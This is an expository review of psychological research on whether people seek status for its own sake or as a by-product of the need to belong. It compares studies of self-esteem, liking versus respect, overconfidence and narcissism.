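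Depressed people may place themselves lower on the ladder than their neighbours would place them, so this link is hard to interpret. Sheldon Cohen's study of colds is less open to this objection. Cohen exposed 106 people to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days, and those who had placed themselves lower on the ladder were more likely to develop an infection. Poverty and bad habits do not seem to explain such findings, because the link between status and health persisted in every study that controlled for income, education and occupation, and in every study that controlled for habits such as smoking and diet. However, researchers did not assign these people their status, so some other difference between them may have affected both their status and their health.

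### Attention, effort and stress

Anderson and colleagues repeat a story from Carolyn and Muzafer Sherif as evidence that people watch status closely. The vice presidents of a company all had identical offices, each with a one-pen desk set. One of them moved up to a two-pen set, and within four days all the vice presidents had three pens.

Mast and Hall photographed 96 people with their colleagues, cut out each pair and pasted them on a white background. Observers guessed who had the higher rank, and their guesses correlated 0.73 with the truth. People also judge their own status fairly accurately, although they flatter themselves about most other desirable qualities. But people could watch status closely without wanting it for its own sake, just as waiters soon learn to spot big tippers because they want the money.

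Much of the evidence that people make an effort to gain status could also be explained by a desire to be liked. In laboratory games, people contribute more to a common fund when others can see what they give, and the generous players gain respect. In another experiment, people who had just imagined starting a job with good prospects of promotion were more likely to choose environmentally friendly products over more luxurious ones. But buyers of green products strike others as caring and altruistic, so people might choose them to be liked. Self-promotion and refusing help are better evidence, because they may win people respect while making them less liked.

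The most impressive evidence on threats to status is a meta-analysis by Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), which covers 208 studies of the stress hormone cortisol. Anderson and colleagues report that cortisol rose most when other people might judge the participants badly. The average effect in those situations was 0.92 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of stressful situations without an audience, such as taking a hard test in private, watching a distressing film or hearing loud noises at random intervals.

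The participants may have feared looking incompetent or being rejected, and Anderson and colleagues favour the first explanation. Most of the studies used public tests of ability, such as mental arithmetic in front of an audience, with a high chance of failure. Incompetence reliably lowers a person's status, but whether it makes others dislike them is less clear. In some studies people liked less competent individuals better than highly competent ones, and people tend to choose friends of similar ability.

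This argument is about what an audience would actually think, but the stress depends on what the participant expects the audience to think. The students in DeBono and Muraven's poster experiment felt about as disliked as disrespected after reading contemptuous comments on their ability. Someone who has just failed at subtraction in front of strangers may also feel both, even if the strangers warm to him. The cortisol studies show that people find failing in public much worse than failing in private, but they don't show whether people mind losing respect or losing affection.

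Another finding does suggest that the two motives differ. People with high status seem to care more about status than others do. Students with more status in their dormitory had a larger cortisol response to a public test, and so did army recruits who ranked higher among their peers. Blader and Chen told some participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry, and these participants became more concerned about whether the other side respected them.

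By contrast, people with a few close friends seem to lose interest in making more. If people can have enough friends but never enough respect, the desire for status does not work like the need to belong. However, in the 1958 experiment on satiation, children became less responsive to praise after an adult admired them. People with high status also have more to lose, and Pettit, Yong and Spataro found that people will pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it.

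### Deriving status from belonging

Anderson and colleagues write that Leary, Jongman-Sereno and Diebels, in their 2014 chapter, and the psychologist Kennon Sheldon, in a 2011 article, treat the desire for status as a by-product of the need to belong rather than as a fundamental motive.

There are good reasons to think that people want status because they want to belong. People want to be close to those they admire as well as those they like. A group that has to lose a member will try to keep the ones it needs most, so being useful gives some protection to people who aren't sure they are loved. Parents often show affection and admiration together, for example when a child first reads a page aloud, so the child could learn to want admiration as a sign of affection.

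People who learn to want status because it brings affection might keep wanting it even where it brings none. A miser, similarly, may start out wanting money for what it buys and end up wanting only to have it. If the desire for status develops in this way, adults might want status for its own sake even though they would never have wanted it without the need to belong. Studies of adults who already have both desires could not easily rule this out.

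The dispute is also partly about what a need is. In *Integrating Theories of Psychological Needs-as-Requirements and Psychological Needs-as-Motives*, Prentice, Halusic and Sheldon (2014) distinguish between needs as motives that direct behaviour and needs as experiences that everyone requires to do well. Sheldon tried to combine the two conceptions in a 2011 article, as the sport psychologist Schüler explains.

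Anderson and colleagues' first criterion concerns what people require, and their second concerns what they seek. People require iodine, for example, but don't seek it. A theorist can therefore leave status off a list of requirements without denying that people everywhere seek it.

### Status in self-determination theory

Deci and Ryan's (2000) self-determination theory is a prominent theory of the second kind. It lists three basic psychological needs: autonomy (feeling that one's actions are one's own), competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Status is not on the list. Deci and Ryan argue that the effects of pursuing and reaching a goal depend on how far people can satisfy these needs in the process. A promotion should therefore do someone good if it brings interesting problems, more say over her working day or colleagues she likes, but little good if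 it brings only a better title.

Some studies find that people who attach great importance to wealth, power and prominence tend to be less happy than others, and that reaching such goals seems to do little for happiness. Anderson and colleagues reply that these studies lump status together with money, power and good looks, so status might make people happier even if the others don't. Anderson, Kraus and colleagues add that longing for status may make people unhappy while having it makes them happy. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that status is a basic need.

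Progress Focused's *Basic psychological needs* (2020), a blog post summarizing the theory's criteria, includes one that the status review does not spell out: a basic need must not arise from the frustration of other needs. If people wanted status only when another need was frustrated, as when a teenager with no friends decides to become famous instead, the desire for status would fail this test. But Blader and Chen's negotiators wanted more respect after hearing that they already had plenty, which we would not expect if the desire only made up for other unmet needs.

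Self-determination theory also suggests that the desire for status could have several sources. People learn from praise that they are competent, deference gives them more control over what happens, and admiration brings them company. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the 'How' and 'Why' of Wellbeing*, a 2022 paper that sorts human motives into broad groups, makes roughly the same division, placing status and esteem under positive relationships, and leadership and social power under autonomy.

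Anderson and colleagues do not fully test whether the desire for status derives from another motive. Under their third criterion, status should have effects beyond those of other fundamental motives, but their eighth prediction covers only belonging. The desire for status could pass that test and still derive from a desire for competence, resources or control.

### Competence, resources and control

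Competence is the easiest of the three to rule out as the only source of the desire for status. If people wanted respect just because it told them they were good at something, a hard test should be about as stressful in private as in public, but Dickerson and Kemeny found that it was much more stressful in public. In another experiment, researchers aroused people's desire for status, and those people then overrated themselves on skills that would earn respect in business, such as critical thinking, but not on athletic or artistic ability. A general wish to feel competent would not explain that selectivity. Tay and Diener's results also suggest that respect matters apart from mastery, although their question about pride makes the two harder to separate.

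There is also decent evidence that people don't want status only for the resources it brings. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler found that people in five countries would give up money for status in the form of applause, which had no monetary value. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would forgo a raise for a more impressive job title. Some may have hoped the title would lead to a better-paid job later, and survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior.

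It is harder to rule out that people want status for the control it brings. Much of the evidence on status at work comes from studies of formal rank, which brings both respect and authority. One study of government employees and military officers found that leaders had lower cortisol and less anxiety. But it measured leadership partly by how many people someone managed, so control over those people's work could explain the result, as could their respect.

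The most direct test comes from Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, who surveyed 315 Americans about their three most important groups. After controls for social class, gender, ethnicity and extraversion, the coefficient linking status to well-being was 0.30. It fell to 0.15 but remained statistically significant when they also controlled for how powerful people felt in those groups, so feeling powerful explained about half of the link. When they controlled for acceptance instead, the coefficient fell to 0.09 and was no longer significant, although the 2015 review cites the published version of this research as showing that status still mattered after that control.

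Anderson, Kraus and colleagues interpret these drops as showing that status makes people happy by making them feel powerful and accepted. But one would also expect the drops if people wanted power and acceptance rather than status itself. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish the two interpretations.

People's differing attitudes to power are another reason to doubt that they want status only as a means to it. Research on the power motive finds that some people seek power and others actively avoid it, whereas the desire for respect seems much more widespread. If people wanted respect only for the power it might bring, those who avoid power should not care about respect. Studying them would be a good way to test this idea.

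### People who prefer low rank

Anderson and colleagues concede that the evidence for universality is thinner than the rest. Respect was associated with happiness in every region that Tay and Diener studied. Other researchers found that higher-ranking employees were more satisfied in countries as different as the United States, Norway and the former Soviet Union. Among the Tsimane', an Amazonian people who hunt and gather, men who earn more spend a larger share of their income on conspicuous items such as watches and radios. Researchers have found little evidence of a consistent difference between men and women. A 2013 study by Hays found that women had the stronger preference for high-status roles, although some researchers had argued that men care more about status.

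Not everyone wants to be at the top, however. In two sets of studies, some people preferred a role with less power and status, such as being an assistant in an art gallery instead of the owner. Anderson, Willer and colleagues found in 2012 that 88% of participants wanted the first or second rank in a laboratory group. When they asked about groups people already belonged to, such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top.

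The review's explanation is that people chose a lower rank when they believed the group expected it of them. This may well be true of many, but it means people will sometimes give up rank to meet others' expectations, perhaps because they want to stay welcome. The review also suggests that people with little hope of high status may come to want it less, to protect themselves. Given both explanations, it is hard to say who would count as a real exception to the desire for status.

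A better defence is that low rank is not the same as low status. The gallery assistant may want the owner and customers to respect her work without wanting to run a business. Studies of preferred rank are evidence against a universal desire for the highest rank, but much weaker evidence against a universal desire for respect.

People may also understate how much they want status. *Be careful what you wish for* (2024) reports that groups give less status to people who seem to desire it. People who want status therefore have a good reason to deny it, and how they react to losing it is a better guide than what they say. Anderson and colleagues accept that their hypothesis would be seriously weakened if people could lose status with "cool indifference". A man may sincerely not want to chair a committee, but he would probably still mind if the other members laughed at the idea of offering him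 the position.

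## Studies that measure liking and respect side by side

A committee member whose colleagues laugh at the idea of him as chairman may be upset because he has lost their respect or because he thinks they don't like him. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to measure how liked and how respected the same people feel, and see what each feeling predicts. They have usually looked at self-esteem, because two theories disagree about what it is for.

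### Two theories of self-esteem

Sociometer theory, which Leary and colleagues proposed in 1995, treats self-esteem as an internal gauge of acceptance. People in early human groups relied on each other for food, protection and care during illness, so they would have benefited from noticing quickly when others were losing interest in them. According to the theory, a drop in self-esteem feels bad, much as hunger does, and prompts people to be friendlier until others accept them again.

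The theory originally held that self-esteem depends on being liked and included. In 2000, Leary and Baumeister published a revised version in which it depends on relational value, meaning how much others value their relationship with a person, for whatever reason. Under this version, a student who fails an exam might lose self-esteem because she expects to matter less to people, even if they like her as much as before. The revised version fits more findings but is harder to refute, since almost any success or failure could change how much others value a relationship.

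Hierometer theory, which Nikhila Mahadevan, Aiden Gregg and others introduced in *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* (2016), treats self-regard, including both self-esteem and narcissism, as a gauge of status. People who compete for status can lose, sometimes badly. Mahadevan and colleagues compare the decision to compete to poker, in which a player with good cards should raise and a player with poor cards should fold. High self-regard supposedly makes people assert themselves, and low self-regard makes them give way, so they avoid contests they would probably lose.

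*Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2021) illustrates the danger with a study of German fighter pilots in the Second World War. After an armed forces bulletin praised one pilot for shooting down ten British planes in a day, pilots who had once served with him shot down more planes overall. The aces among them scored many more kills and survived as often as before, while the others scored only slightly more and died at a higher rate.

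A hierometer would make people with little status less inclined to compete for more of it, whereas hunger makes people look for food. In an older theory by the anthropologist Jerome Barkow, low self-esteem should instead make people more assertive, so that they regain lost status. The hierometer theory fits better with the finding that people with high status care more about status than others do.

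Sociometer theory and hierometer theory are compatible, since self-esteem could depend on both acceptance and status. They differ on what happens when a person loses status but is accepted as much as before. Hierometer theory predicts that her self-esteem will fall. The original sociometer theory gives no reason to expect that, and the revised version could explain either result.

Sociometer theory predicts that low self-esteem makes people friendlier, whereas hierometer theory predicts that it makes them more submissive. In the two surveys in *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, people with higher self-esteem described themselves as more assertive (correlations of 0.48 and 0.39), as hierometer theory predicts. They also described themselves as friendlier (0.25 and 0.21), the opposite of what the researchers had tentatively expected from sociometer theory. This isn't strong evidence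 against sociometer theory, which is about what people do when their self-esteem drops. Friendly people may have high self-esteem because others like them.

### Early studies that mixed liking with respect

Much of the early evidence for sociometer theory fits hierometer theory equally well. In 1995, Leary and his colleagues asked people how they would feel about themselves after various events and how they thought others would react. The two sets of answers rose and fell together. But the events included dropping out of college, getting a poor evaluation from a boss, and being "accepted into an honor society". Despite the word "accepted", membership mostly shows that people think highly of someone's marks.

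Mahadevan and colleagues found two problems in Koch and Shepperd's 2008 experiments. The acceptance feedback included statements about admiration and respect. Participants also received their competence feedback from a computer, as a single percentile, but their acceptance feedback from a friend, as three ratings. If one kind of feedback had a bigger effect, the reason could have been its source.

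Leary, Cottrell and Phillips (2001), in *Deconfounding the effects of dominance and social acceptance on self-esteem*, tried to separate the effects of acceptance from those of dominance. In two experiments, they gave members of laboratory groups false feedback about how accepted and how dominant they were. Each kind of feedback affected self-esteem independently of the other, whether or not participants had described themselves as especially sensitive to being accepted or to being dominant. In a third study, a survey, perceived acceptance explained substantially more of the variation in people's usual self-esteem than perceived dominance did. People with high self-esteem also tended to feel accepted by particular people in their lives, but were no more likely than others to think those people saw them as dominant.

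These results favour acceptance over dominance, but they don't show that acceptance matters more than respect. A woman may be glad her sister doesn't find her domineering and still want her sister's respect.

### Surveys that ask about both

In *Testing an Integrative Model of Respect*, Huo, Binning and Molina (2009) surveyed 1,377 pupils at two Los Angeles-area high schools. Five questions asked about status, such as whether people at school valued the pupil's opinions and respected her achievements. Four asked about liking, such as whether people felt warmly towards her. Pupils who felt respected also tended to feel liked, with a correlation of 0.57.

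The researchers then tested whether all nine questions measured the same thing. They fitted one model in which a single factor explained the answers, and another with two related factors. On a common measure of misfit, which should ideally be 0.05 or lower, the two-factor model scored 0.07 and the one-factor model 0.13. So the pupils distinguished between liking and respect, at least when answering specific questions.

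Liking and status also differed in what they predicted. Pupils who felt respected were more engaged with their school, meaning they were proud of it and willing to help out. The coefficient for status was 0.45, while that for liking was 0.09 and not significant. For well-being, which combined self-esteem and mental health, the coefficients were 0.31 for liking and 0.20 for status.

The teenagers also answered a question about whether people at school had "a lot of respect for me". Their answers correlated 0.57 with liking and 0.52 with status. When Huo and colleagues controlled each for the other, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.28. To these teenagers, "respect" apparently meant being liked at least as much as it meant being admired. If adults use the word the same way, the Gallup World Poll's question about being treated with respect may partly measure acceptance, which would weaken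 Tay and Diener's evidence for status.

The two surveys in *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* had 626 and 680 participants, mostly living in the United States. They used longer questionnaires, with extra statements such as "see me as an important person". Status and acceptance correlated at 0.64 in the first survey and 0.63 in the second. Each predicted self-esteem after controlling for the other and for narcissism. The partial correlations, which measure the link that remains after such controls, were 0.35 in both surveys for status, and 0.25 and 0.29 for acceptance. Narcissism also went with status, at 0.28 and 0.25, but its partial correlations with acceptance were slightly negative, at −0.05 and −0.11.

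Mahadevan, Gregg and Constantine Sedikides then surveyed another 940 people from more than 60 countries and 627 people in the United States. They registered their predictions and analysis plan for the second survey in advance, and used different questionnaires for self-esteem and narcissism.

In the larger sample, three of the questions did not belong with either status or acceptance. They asked whether others approved of the person's behaviour, conduct and way of life, and Mahadevan and colleagues left them out. Huo and colleagues had counted two of these as measures of status, so their results for status may partly reflect approval. A pupil who thinks her teachers approve of how she behaves may well be keener to help out at school, whether or not anyone admires her.

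Status and acceptance again predicted self-esteem about equally well. In the sample of 940, the partial correlations were 0.30 for status and 0.31 for acceptance, and in the sample of 627 they were 0.42 and 0.35. For narcissism, the partial correlations in the two samples were 0.31 and 0.40 with status, and 0.01 and −0.22 with acceptance. So in the sample of 627, people who felt less liked tended to be more narcissistic than others with the same status.

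In the larger sample, the researchers also checked whether the results depended on gender, age or personality. The link between status and self-esteem was stronger among introverts, and the link between acceptance and self-esteem was stronger among younger and more agreeable people. But these differences were small, and both links held for most people.

M. A. Fournier's 2009 study of adolescents also found that status and acceptance each predicted self-esteem after controlling for the other. Mahadevan and colleagues cite the study in their 2021 paper.

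Anderson, Kraus and colleagues' research on status and happiness is less useful here, because only one of its four studies, a survey of 315 Americans, measured acceptance. People with higher status felt much more accepted, with a coefficient of 0.65. Status had no significant separate effect on happiness once acceptance was controlled for, but 315 people are too few to rule out a modest effect when the two measures are so closely related.

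### One cause measured twice

Suppose an office has two slightly inaccurate thermometers, and someone uses their readings to predict how many people will take off their jumpers. The two readings together give a better estimate of the temperature than either does alone, so each helps to predict the number of jumpers removed even after controlling for the other, although both thermometers measure the same temperature.

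Questionnaires about liking and respect could work in the same way. Suppose that a single hidden variable, such as a general sense that others value one, affects self-esteem with a weight of 0.5. (All the variables here are in standard units.) The questions about liking and the questions about respect both measure this hidden variable, each with a reliability of 0.7. In other words, 70% of the variation in each score comes from the hidden variable and the rest is random error. The results follow from simple arithmetic:

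- The two scores correlate 0.7 with each other.
- Each score correlates √0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.42 with self-esteem.
- When an analysis includes both scores, each has a coefficient of 0.42 ÷ (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.25.

In this example, neither liking nor respect has an effect of its own on self-esteem. But in a survey of 940 people, a coefficient of 0.25 would be about six times its standard error, so the researchers would confidently report that each independently predicts self-esteem. A larger sample would only make the misleading result more precise. Better questions would help little, because the coefficients would still be about 0.25 with a reliability of 0.9.

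The simplest version of this objection, that both sets of questions measure the same thing with random error, does not fit the real surveys. Mahadevan and colleagues' questions were more reliable than those in the example, at 0.87 for status and 0.90 for acceptance. If both sets measured the same thing, the scores should have correlated at nearly 0.9, but they correlated at only 0.57. When the researchers fitted a model that estimates and removes random error, both coefficients for self-esteem remained substantial, at 0.37 for status and 0.33 for acceptance.

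However, these reliability figures only measure how consistently people answer similar questions. Several of the status questions mention success or importance, so someone with an impressive job might agree with all of them, and his answers would reflect his job as well as how valued he felt. The results for self-esteem cannot rule out the possibility that it depends only on one general sense of being valued, and that the status and acceptance questions each also measure something else that has no effect on it.

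Results for several outcomes are more informative. If a single hidden variable explained all the results, the score that measured it better would correlate more strongly with every outcome, and always by the same proportion. The correlation for status divided by the correlation for acceptance should then be roughly the same for every outcome. In the table, the pupils are Huo and colleagues' sample, the groups of 626 and 680 come from the 2016 paper, and the groups of 940 and 627 come from the later surveys.

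| Sample | Outcome | Correlation with status | Correlation with acceptance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,377 pupils | Identifying with the school | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| 1,377 pupils | Helping the school | 0.38 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| 1,377 pupils | Self-esteem | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 1,377 pupils | Mental health | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 626 adults | Self-esteem | 0.63 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 626 adults | Narcissism | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
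| 680 adults | Self-esteem | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 680 adults | Narcissism | 0.35 | 0.17 | 2.1 |
| 940 adults | Self-esteem | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 940 adults | Narcissism | 0.37 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 627 adults | Self-esteem | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| 627 adults | Narcissism | 0.36 | 0.09 | 4.0 |

In all four adult samples, the ratio is close to 1 for self-esteem but clearly higher for narcissism. A single hidden variable could explain either result alone, but not both. The pupils' answers show a smaller difference of the same kind, with status more closely linked to school engagement than to well-being.

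Narcissists may simply exaggerate their status, though, since someone with a grandiose opinion of himself will probably say that others look up to him whether or not they do. Mahadevan and colleagues found that each of their status questions correlated with narcissism, so no single question was responsible for the result. But a narcissist who exaggerates would presumably do so on every question. To rule this out, researchers have to change people's status instead of asking about it.

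### Forecasts from an invented test

When researchers assign status and acceptance at random and independently, the two are no longer correlated, so the effect of one can't be mistaken for the effect of the other. If participants misunderstand or disbelieve what they are told about their status, the effect of status will look weaker, but the effect of acceptance won't look stronger as a result.

Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides did this in their two forecast experiments, and they worked hard to make the invented test believable. They advertised the study as "Which Way Is Your Life Heading?" and said the university was running it with a London company. Students read a fake journal article attributed to an eminent professor and signed an official-looking form with the company's logo. The test mixed questions on vocabulary, mathematics and logic with questions on reading faces and solving emotional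 problems. Afterwards, a small clock appeared on the screen for five seconds while the computer supposedly worked out the results.

Each forecast included a percentile, a diagram and several paragraphs of explanation. Students given the good forecast for acceptance read that they would have close relationships and that people would enjoy their company, while those given the bad one read that people would find them "unfriendly and cold". The researchers excluded students who guessed the study's purpose, six of the original 110 in the first experiment and 20 of the 283 in the second.

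The students then estimated their own future status and acceptance on eight-point scales. In the first experiment, those given a good status forecast expected much more status than those given a bad one (6.22 against 3.75), but not more acceptance (5.04 against 5.38). Forecasts of acceptance likewise had no effect on expected status. The comments in DeBono and Muraven's poster experiment did not have such separate effects.

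The status forecast affected students' self-esteem even though it left their expected acceptance unchanged. Students with a good status forecast averaged 5.35 for self-esteem on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.54 for those with a bad one. This suggests that they did not care about respect only as a sign that people would like them. The averages for good and bad acceptance forecasts were 5.22 and 4.61, a difference that was only just significant.

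In the second experiment, students answered a single question about how they felt about themselves overall, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 8 (very good).

| | Good acceptance forecast | Bad acceptance forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Good status forecast | 6.87 | 4.94 |
| Bad status forecast | 4.37 | 3.94 |

This time the effect of each forecast depended on the other. A good acceptance forecast raised the average by 1.93 points among students who expected high status, but by only 0.43 points, not a significant difference, among those who expected low status after reading that people would think them foolish. This pattern did not appear in the first experiment, so it may not be reliable.

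Students who expected respect without affection also felt slightly but significantly better about themselves than students who expected affection without respect. This is contrary to what Leary and his colleagues' speculation might suggest, though a person can have high self-esteem and still be unhappy.

However, the status forecasts covered money and intelligence as well as respect. The good one predicted a prestigious career and complete economic security. The bad one predicted money trouble and described students as less intellectually gifted than most of their peers. Many people would feel worse about themselves after reading this even if nobody else ever found out. The acceptance forecasts included nothing comparable, so the experiments can't show whether respect itself matters more than acceptance.

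The experiments are also consistent with the revised sociometer theory. Self-esteem might depend on a person's total value to others, with respect and affection each adding to it. In that case, someone whose self-esteem rises with both could have a single motive, to be valued. The researchers even told students that status and acceptance were two forms of "social value". To show that they don't just add to one total, the experiments need an outcome on which status and acceptance have different effects.

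Narcissism was meant to be that outcome. In the first experiment, a good status forecast raised it significantly, from 3.61 to 4.01 on an eight-point scale. A good acceptance forecast raised it from 3.67 to 3.91, which was not significant. But increases of 0.40 and 0.24 points are not very different, and with 104 students the difference could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment had a clearer result because the two forecasts had opposite effects. Good news about status raised narcissism from 3.79 to 4.19, while good news about acceptance lowered it from 4.22 to 3.73. This would be hard to explain if both forecasts worked only by raising a person's total value to others. But the measure was a single scale from "humble" to "narcissistic", and students who had just read that people would find them cold may have moved towards "narcissistic" because it sounded like the sort of person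 the test had described.

Together, these studies support the claim that narcissism follows status alone more strongly than any one of them does. Exaggeration could explain the survey results but not the experimental ones, because the experiments chose at random who received good news. The odd single-question scale affects only the second experiment, whereas the surveys used established questionnaires with up to 40 items.

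### Later studies of respect and self-esteem

The 2021 paper by Mahadevan and colleagues reported five more studies, with 2,018 participants in total, that compared respect with socioeconomic status (income, education and occupation). In two surveys, both predicted self-esteem, but respect was the stronger predictor and statistically accounted for the link between socioeconomic status and self-esteem. In an experiment that manipulated respect, people in the higher-respect condition had higher self-esteem. In another experiment, higher socioeconomic status raised self-esteem, apparently because people expected it to bring respect.

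These results make it less likely that the promises of money in the earlier forecasts explain the whole effect of status. They provide little evidence about acceptance, since the studies compared respect with socioeconomic status and not with liking. The same three researchers ran both sets of experiments, so a replication of the fake forecasts by another laboratory, preferably without the promises of wealth, would be more convincing than another study by the same team.

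### Whether any outcome follows acceptance alone

School engagement and narcissism both seem to depend more on status than on acceptance. The evidence for two separate processes would be stronger if another outcome depended on acceptance and not on status, because it would be harder to argue that status is simply the better measure of how much others value a person.

Among the boys in Huo and colleagues' study, liking predicted well-being but status did not, with a coefficient of only 0.04. The same was true of Asian American and White pupils, whose coefficient for status was 0.11 and not significant. Among girls, and among African American and Latino pupils, both predicted well-being. The researchers had not predicted these differences. Perhaps respect matters more to people who can't take it for granted, but this would explain the difference between boys and girls only if girls also got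 less respect at school.

Even in the whole sample, the evidence that liking matters more for well-being is fragile. Liking and status had almost identical simple correlations with self-esteem and with mental health, as the table above shows. Liking had the larger effect in the researchers' model, probably because the liking questions were less reliable than the status questions (0.76 against 0.86), so the model adjusted the effect of liking upwards by more.

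Huo and colleagues also describe a 2005 experiment by Russell Spears and others that manipulated liking and competence separately. The people who felt worst were those whose group thought them highly competent but didn't like them much. They felt worse even than people whom the group neither liked nor thought competent, which would not be expected if competence partly substituted for liking. Perhaps it is especially unpleasant to be useful to people who don't care about you. This result seems to conflict with the forecast experiments, in which respect without affection was better for self-esteem than neither. But the forecasts were about a whole life rather than one group, and feeling hurt is different from having a low opinion of oneself.

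Research on children points weakly in the other direction. In 2015, Brummelman and colleagues found that children whose parents overvalued them tended to be more narcissistic, while children whose parents were warm tended to have higher self-esteem. Warmth is a form of acceptance, and overvaluation resembles status in some ways. But a parent's exaggerated opinion differs from respect from other people, and self-esteem clearly responded to respect in the forecast experiments.

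Loneliness is a more promising outcome to test. A surgeon whose colleagues deeply respect her but never ask her to lunch may well be lonely, and more respect probably wouldn't help. Neither Huo and colleagues' survey nor the four surveys of adults measured loneliness, although a few extra questions would have been enough to measure it.

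## People who want one more than the other, and choices between them

A surgeon who is well respected but has little company may not mind. She may have spent twenty years building her reputation because she wanted it for its own sake, or because she hoped it would bring invitations. The dispute about motives is about what people want, but surveys of how liked and respected people feel measure what they have, and so can't distinguish these two cases.

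If people want status only because they want to belong, those who care little about acceptance should care little about status too. When status and acceptance conflict, people should choose acceptance, unless they misjudge the situation or expect respect to win them acceptance later.

### Questionnaires about wanting

Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Where I Am and Where I Want to Be*, measured how much 680 adults, most of whom lived in the United States, wanted status and inclusion. Ten statements concerned status, such as "Above all, I want to be successful", and ten concerned inclusion, such as "Above all, I want to be accepted". People who agreed more with one set tended to agree more with the other (the correlation was 0.45, or about 0.51 after correcting for random error in the answers). Even with that correction, how much people want inclusion accounts for only about a quarter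 of the variation in how much they want status, and plenty of people want one much more than the other.

The wording makes the correlation hard to interpret. A person can want success without wanting respect; a man might want to finish a marathon without caring who knows about it. This could make the two wishes look more distinct than they are. But nobody can want two things above all, so people who agree with both sets may just tend to agree with strong statements, which would make the wishes look more alike.

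Some questionnaires come closer to the definition of status than others. One that Flynn and colleagues gave to business students included "I want my peers to respect me and hold me in high esteem". Ryan, Hicks and Midgley asked schoolchildren whether they agreed that "It is important to me to belong to the popular group at school". Anderson and colleagues cite the results as evidence about status, but a lonely child could agree with that statement without wanting anyone to look up to her.

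### Wanting and having

Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides also asked the 680 adults how respected and accepted they felt, and measured their self-esteem and anxiety. These are probably the same 680 people as in the second survey in *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, because the sample size and several correlations match exactly. If so, only the answers about what they wanted are new evidence. The table gives standardized coefficients from analyses that included all four measures together.

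| | Self-esteem | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling respected | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Feeling accepted | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| Wanting status | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Wanting acceptance | −0.17 | 0.15 |

People who felt respected or accepted were better off, but people who strongly wanted respect or acceptance were worse off. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it can't show whether wanting these things makes people anxious or anxious people want them more.

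Mahadevan and colleagues found that feeling respected went with higher self-esteem to about the same extent in people who said they cared about status and people who said they didn't. The same was true of acceptance. They had expected people who badly wanted admiration to suffer more from not getting it. The results fit the idea that people need respect and acceptance whether or not they seek them.

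People who felt more respected tended to want status more, with a correlation of 0.16. For acceptance the correlation was −0.08, so people who felt less accepted tended to want acceptance more. The difference in direction fits the earlier findings that people with high status care more about it and that people with close friends lose interest in making new ones. But both correlations are small, and the second is barely significant.

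### Overconfidence

In 2012, Anderson, Brion and others found that people with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident about their abilities, whereas people with a stronger need to belong were not. Overconfidence can help people who want status to get it.

*Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026), a replication whose plan the journal accepted in advance, again found that people who wanted status more were more overconfident. The coefficient was 0.19 with the original questionnaire and 0.31 with a different one. The same researchers then put people in either a competitive or a cooperative group. People in the competitive group wanted status more, and people who wanted status more were more overconfident. But the researchers did not find a direct effect of competition on overconfidence, so it remains unclear whether wanting status causes overconfidence.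 Confident people may instead want status because they expect to get it.

If the two desires were the same, the need to belong should have predicted overconfidence as well. However, the desire for status could still be one way of pursuing acceptance that only some people adopt. Suppose two brothers both badly want to be loved, and one tries to be funny while the other tries to be brilliant. Only the second would score as a status-seeker on a questionnaire, and he might well be more overconfident, even though both ultimately want the same thing.

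### Narcissists

Someone who wants a great deal of status but not much acceptance would be harder to explain. Grandiose narcissists seem to be like this. Grandiose narcissism, the kind discussed so far, is a personality trait, not a disorder. Grapsas et al. (2020) argue that it is rooted in a desire for status, which overshadows other motives, including the desire for close relationships.

In one model, narcissists choose situations that offer a chance of status, such as public and hierarchical ones, and watch for signs of their own and others' status. They then judge whether they can gain more status by promoting themselves or by putting someone else down, and act accordingly. Over time this sequence becomes a habit.

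The model makes three claims about how narcissists differ from other people:

- They want status more. They are more likely to daydream about heroism and glory, and they brag more.
- They want it at the expense of other things. When asked to make up stories, they write slightly less about affection and intimacy than other people do, and they are more likely to think themselves superior even to their partners.
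- They pursue it when it is unwise to. They are more likely to exaggerate their abilities, even when they know that the truth could come out.

This picture fits the finding that narcissism rises when people get good news about their status. However, some of the evidence concerns power, fame and wealth rather than respect. The evidence also shows only that narcissists want affection less than other people do, so they may still want it.

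*Conceptualizing grandiose and vulnerable narcissism as alternative status‐seeking strategies* (Mahadevan, 2024) compares grandiose narcissists with vulnerable ones, who also feel entitled but are shy, insecure and prone to shame. In two surveys by Mahadevan and Jordan, both kinds of narcissist strongly desired status, even after controlling for their desire for inclusion, but only the grandiose ones felt they had achieved it. Some evidence suggests that grandiose narcissists want inclusion less than other people do, while vulnerable narcissists want both status and inclusion.

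Vulnerable narcissists tend to describe themselves as fearful or preoccupied in close relationships, so they might want status because they aren't sure anyone loves them. Grandiose narcissists describe themselves either as secure or as having little need of closeness. If they are right about themselves, insecurity can't be the reason they want status.

People who want status more than acceptance are the best evidence so far that status can be wanted for reasons other than acceptance. But they may have first wanted status as a way to gain affection and kept wanting it after that reason was gone, as a miser keeps wanting money after he has lost the wish to spend it.

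### Winning respect at the cost of liking

Anderson and colleagues point out that people often do things that win them respect but don't make them more popular, and may even make them less popular. This counts against the theory that people seek respect in order to be liked. However, these people may have misjudged how others would react, or they may be accepting being liked less now for a more secure place in the group later.

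Self-promotion is the clearest case of a choice between status and being liked. Powers and Zuroff found that people thought a self-promoting stranger more competent but less appealing. Ratings of competence also correlate much more strongly with status (0.72 in one study) than with liking (0.23 in another).

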